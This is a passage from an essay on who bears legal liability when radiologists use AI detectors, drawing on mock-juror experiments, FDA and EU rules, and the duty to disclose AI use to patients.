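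In the United States, the FDA doesn't require every tool to let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device, and so isn't subject to the FDA's device rules, if it meets several conditions. One is that a clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she needn't rely primarily on the software. The FDA kept this condition when it revised its guidance in January 2026.

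Software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption, however clearly its results are explained. A nodule detector is therefore a device, and the FDA can clear it on evidence of its performance even if nobody can follow its reasoning. IDx-DR, the retinal screener, doesn't need a physician's review. The condition that clinicians be able to review the basis for a suggestion matters more for a language model that suggests diagnoses from a patient's notes, because its developer has a reason to show them that basis. Even then, the rule doesn't require clinicians to review it.

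### Experiments with mock jurors

In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (November 2026), Bettelheim reported that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The article's main figures come from an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, *Randomized study of the impact of AI on perceived legal liability for radiologists*, published in NEJM AI in June 2025. Courts have still decided few cases about AI in radiology, so experiments like this are the best available evidence of how juries might behave.

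According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, which Bettelheim describes as lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the others, the radiologist had used AI that either found the abnormality or also missed it, and the researchers told some participants how often the AI made mistakes.

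In the brain bleed case, participants sided with the patient:

- about 56% of the time when the case didn't mention AI
- 50% of the time when the AI had missed the bleed too
- 72.9% of the time when the AI had found it
- about a third of the time when the AI had missed it and they knew its false omission rate, the share of its clear results that are wrong.

When the AI had found the lung cancer that the radiologist missed, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient. Giving participants an error rate helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI.

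Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it doesn't. This explains less well why telling participants the error rate also helped a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. Perhaps they reasoned that if the AI's clear results are seldom wrong, it was reasonable to believe this one.

A correct AI result is some reason to blame the radiologist, because it shows that the bleed was detectable and that she dismissed a warning. But participants judged her knowing that the patient had been harmed, which she didn't know when she dismissed the flag. If most of the tool's flags are false alarms, a competent radiologist has to dismiss most of them, but a jury will hear only about the one she was wrong to dismiss.

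Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects how often people side with the patient. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient whose brain bleed the AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist overruled it, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage after receiving a drug that makes bleeding worse. Among participants told that she had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those told that she had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

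The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so participants were giving her credit for how she reached it. The experiment can't separate the benefit of reading twice from the benefit of reading before seeing the AI's result. According to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, nobody knows whether a second reading would still protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

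### Earlier experiments on treatment advice

Jurors had already shown some sympathy for doctors who follow AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

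Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new American participants and added German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' responses matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American courts use lay juries.

| Average reasonableness (1 to 7) | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
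| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give an unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give an unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Unsurprisingly, every group thought worst of the doctor who rejected standard advice, since that doctor had departed from both the AI and normal practice. Doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave the normal dose earned no clear credit for it, although legal scholars had expected the law to protect doctors who stick to standard care.

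Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a replication, and the four ratings are in the same order, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Differences in recruitment or wording might explain this, or Americans may have become less impressed by AI. The finding that accepting and rejecting unusual advice were "equivalent" is also weaker than it sounds, because the researchers counted any difference smaller than half a standard deviation as equivalent, and the average penalty for rejecting standard advice was slightly smaller than that.

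In these experiments, as in Bernstein's, overruling AI was risky when the AI turned out to be right. But they concern treatment, where jurors can use a guideline to judge what is normal, whereas a radiologist deciding whether a shadow is a nodule has no equivalent of a standard dose to rely on. They also had no comparison condition without AI, so only Bernstein's experiment can show whether having a tool leaves the doctor worse off than having none.

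None of the participants heard opposing experts, deliberated with other jurors or saw the scan. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, although lawyers consider what a jury would do when they negotiate.

### One nodule, four outcomes

Suppose the man with the cough has a small cancer on his chest X-ray. The detector may mark it or miss it, and the radiologist may follow the detector or override it. The percentages come from the brain bleed case, which has fuller results.

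| | She follows the detector | She overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector is right and marks the cancer | She reports it, and he has no missed diagnosis to sue over | She misses it, and about 73% of jurors side with him |
| Detector is wrong and marks nothing | She misses it, and about 50% of jurors side with him | She finds it, and he has no missed diagnosis to sue over |

When the detector draws a box, the safest course for her is to agree, even though she doesn't know whether it is right. Suppose she is confident that 100 boxes mark only blood vessels, and she is right about 98 of them. Sending all 100 patients for a CT scan would find two cancers and give 98 people a scan they didn't need. Some patients would accept that trade. But the threat of a lawsuit pushes her towards the scans whether or not the trade is a good one, because the 98 are unlikely to sue. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein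 worries about this kind of defensive medicine.

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey, 21 of 65 radiologists were worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI, and 20 agreed that frequent false alarms made them second-guess themselves.

When the tool draws no box, the law gives the radiologist little reason to look harder. In the earlier example, rechecking 1,000 films took about 33 hours and found two missed nodules. Suppose, for illustration, that one missed nodule in 20 leads to a lawsuit and that patients win half of these. She would have to spend more than 650 hours rechecking 20,000 films to avoid losing one case. Most radiologists check because they don't want to miss a cancer.

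This calculation assumes that nobody finds out how she read the film. In a real case, the patient's lawyer could ask for the computer's records, and a jury would probably be less forgiving if it learned she had the film open for four seconds. The experiment with two readings suggests that checking gives a clinician the most legal protection when there is evidence of it.

A saved first reading can also count against her. If she recorded "possible nodule", saw that the software had drawn no box and changed her report to "no nodule", the record proves that she found the cancer and then dismissed it because of the software. A radiologist thinking only of lawsuits might prefer no record, so a hospital that wants independent first readings should require them from all its radiologists.

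### Whether the person who signs should answer alone

Legal doctrine traditionally holds clinicians responsible, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 systematic review. Radiologists are divided. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility when AI causes harm, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

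The best argument for holding the signing clinician answerable is that she is the last person who can stop the error. The developer has never seen the patient, and the hospital's managers can't read the film. Knowing that she must answer for the report gives her a reason to check the film, ask for another view and refuse to sign when she is unsure. The patient also knows whom to ask for an explanation. If responsibility is spread among a radiologist, a hospital and a software company, each can blame the others for years, and the software itself can't bear any blame.

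Supporters of this position can add that medicine has always worked this way. A surgeon who uses a faulty retractor may have a claim against its maker, but she is still responsible for catching any defect she could have noticed.

The other side replies that blaming someone for failing to do what she couldn't do is unfair. Hanhart and Zohar describe a clinician who remains responsible for a conclusion shaped substantially by an output she can't inspect. They argue that nobody can use the skills of checking a tool unless the institution provides the means and the time to question it. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who think too much responsibility shifts to physicians because people assume physicians control the technology. In the research they describe, people consistently held physicians more liable than the companies that sold the AI, the health systems that adopted it or the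 regulators.

Sharing liability also makes practical sense. The developer chooses the training data and the hospital decides how many films a radiologist reads in an evening, but neither has much financial reason to do better if neither pays when a patient is harmed. Suing radiologists one at a time won't fix a detector that fails on films from older machines, and it may take many lawsuits before anyone notices that they all involve the same detector.

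Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, report that the American Medical Association called in November for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. The association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

The demands on companies are easier to defend than the legal shield for clinicians. A radiologist can't allow for a known weakness that the vendor hasn't disclosed, and a patient gains little from suing a company that can't pay. But a broad shield would also protect a radiologist who never looked at the image, and would remove one of the few legal reasons she has to look. A narrower law could protect clinicians who used a tool as the hospital instructed and made the checks they could.

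I think the fairest way to divide responsibility is by what each party could have done to prevent the error. Imagine that the detector and the radiologist both miss the same nodule. If she had time to read the film and didn't, she should answer for it. If the hospital gave her an hour to read forty films, and had cut its staff because the software was supposed to save work, most of the responsibility should move to the hospital. If the vendor knew that the detector did badly on that type of machine and left this out of the instructions, the vendor should pay. Often more than one of these is true, and courts are used to dividing damages between defendants.

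*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that the cause of an error is hard to prove when nobody can see how the system reached its output. A patient can hire another radiologist to reread his film fairly cheaply, but he can't test a company's software on thousands of films. He will therefore tend to sue the radiologist even when the software was more at fault.

A new European product liability directive will soon make it easier to bring claims against developers. It treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Where technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the patient shows that it is likely. Gitau notes that the AI Act leaves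 open how responsibility is divided among clinician, developer and hospital.

The argument for holding the signing clinician responsible doesn't apply to tools that act alone, because no clinician signs the result. If software clears a mammogram and misses a cancer, only the screening programme and the company can answer for it. They should agree how to share the cost of such errors before the programme starts using the software.

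### What telling the patient settles

A doctor's duty to inform a patient is separate from her duty to diagnose him competently. Zhang (2026), in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, explains that courts judge diagnosis and treatment by the standard of a reasonable physician, but judge disclosure by whether it gave a patient enough information to make his decision.

In one of Zhang's cases, which did not involve AI, a court held a hospital liable even though it found nothing wrong with the treatment. A Chinese patient had a fatty lump removed from near her left eye in 1999 and was left with a drooping eyelid. The hospital was liable because nobody had clearly warned her of that complication and she had lost the chance to refuse the operation.

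Whether clinicians must tell patients about AI is less settled. Texas requires practitioners to disclose its use in diagnosis, but many places have no such rule. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a 2026 note in the Michigan Law Review, argues that American law already points towards disclosure. Under *Canterbury v. Spence*, doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important. Courts have applied similar reasoning when a different surgeon operates, a trainee takes part or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. The note proposes that clinicians acknowledge AI once it plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis, but not have to explain how it works or offer care without it.

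That seems a sensible place to draw the line, though "meaningful" will cause arguments. A detector that draws no box may still have changed how the radiologist read the film, and she may not know whether it did. Zhang describes an Australian standard that could help with patients who differ in what they want to know. It requires doctors to volunteer what an ordinary patient would want to know, and to tell a patient more if he has shown that it matters to him. A patient who asks whether AI influenced his diagnosis should get a full answer, even if the hospital tells everyone else in one sentence.

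Disclosure lets a patient ask questions, seek another opinion or, where there is a choice, go elsewhere. It doesn't make the detector more accurate or show that anyone checked it. Nor should it release the clinician from responsibility. If the radiologist never opened the film, telling the man with the cough that she uses AI doesn't excuse her, because his agreement to the use of software didn't include letting it read the film alone.

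A patient who wasn't told will also find it hard to win on that ground alone. In most American states he has to show that he, or a reasonable person in his place, would have decided differently with the information. Most people with a two-month cough would still have had the X-ray. His stronger claim is that somebody should have found the cancer. To prove it, he needs to know what the detector marked, what the radiologist saw before and after using it, and how the hospital had tested it. A sentence on a consent form doesn't tell him any of this, so the hospital has to keep those records and let him see them.
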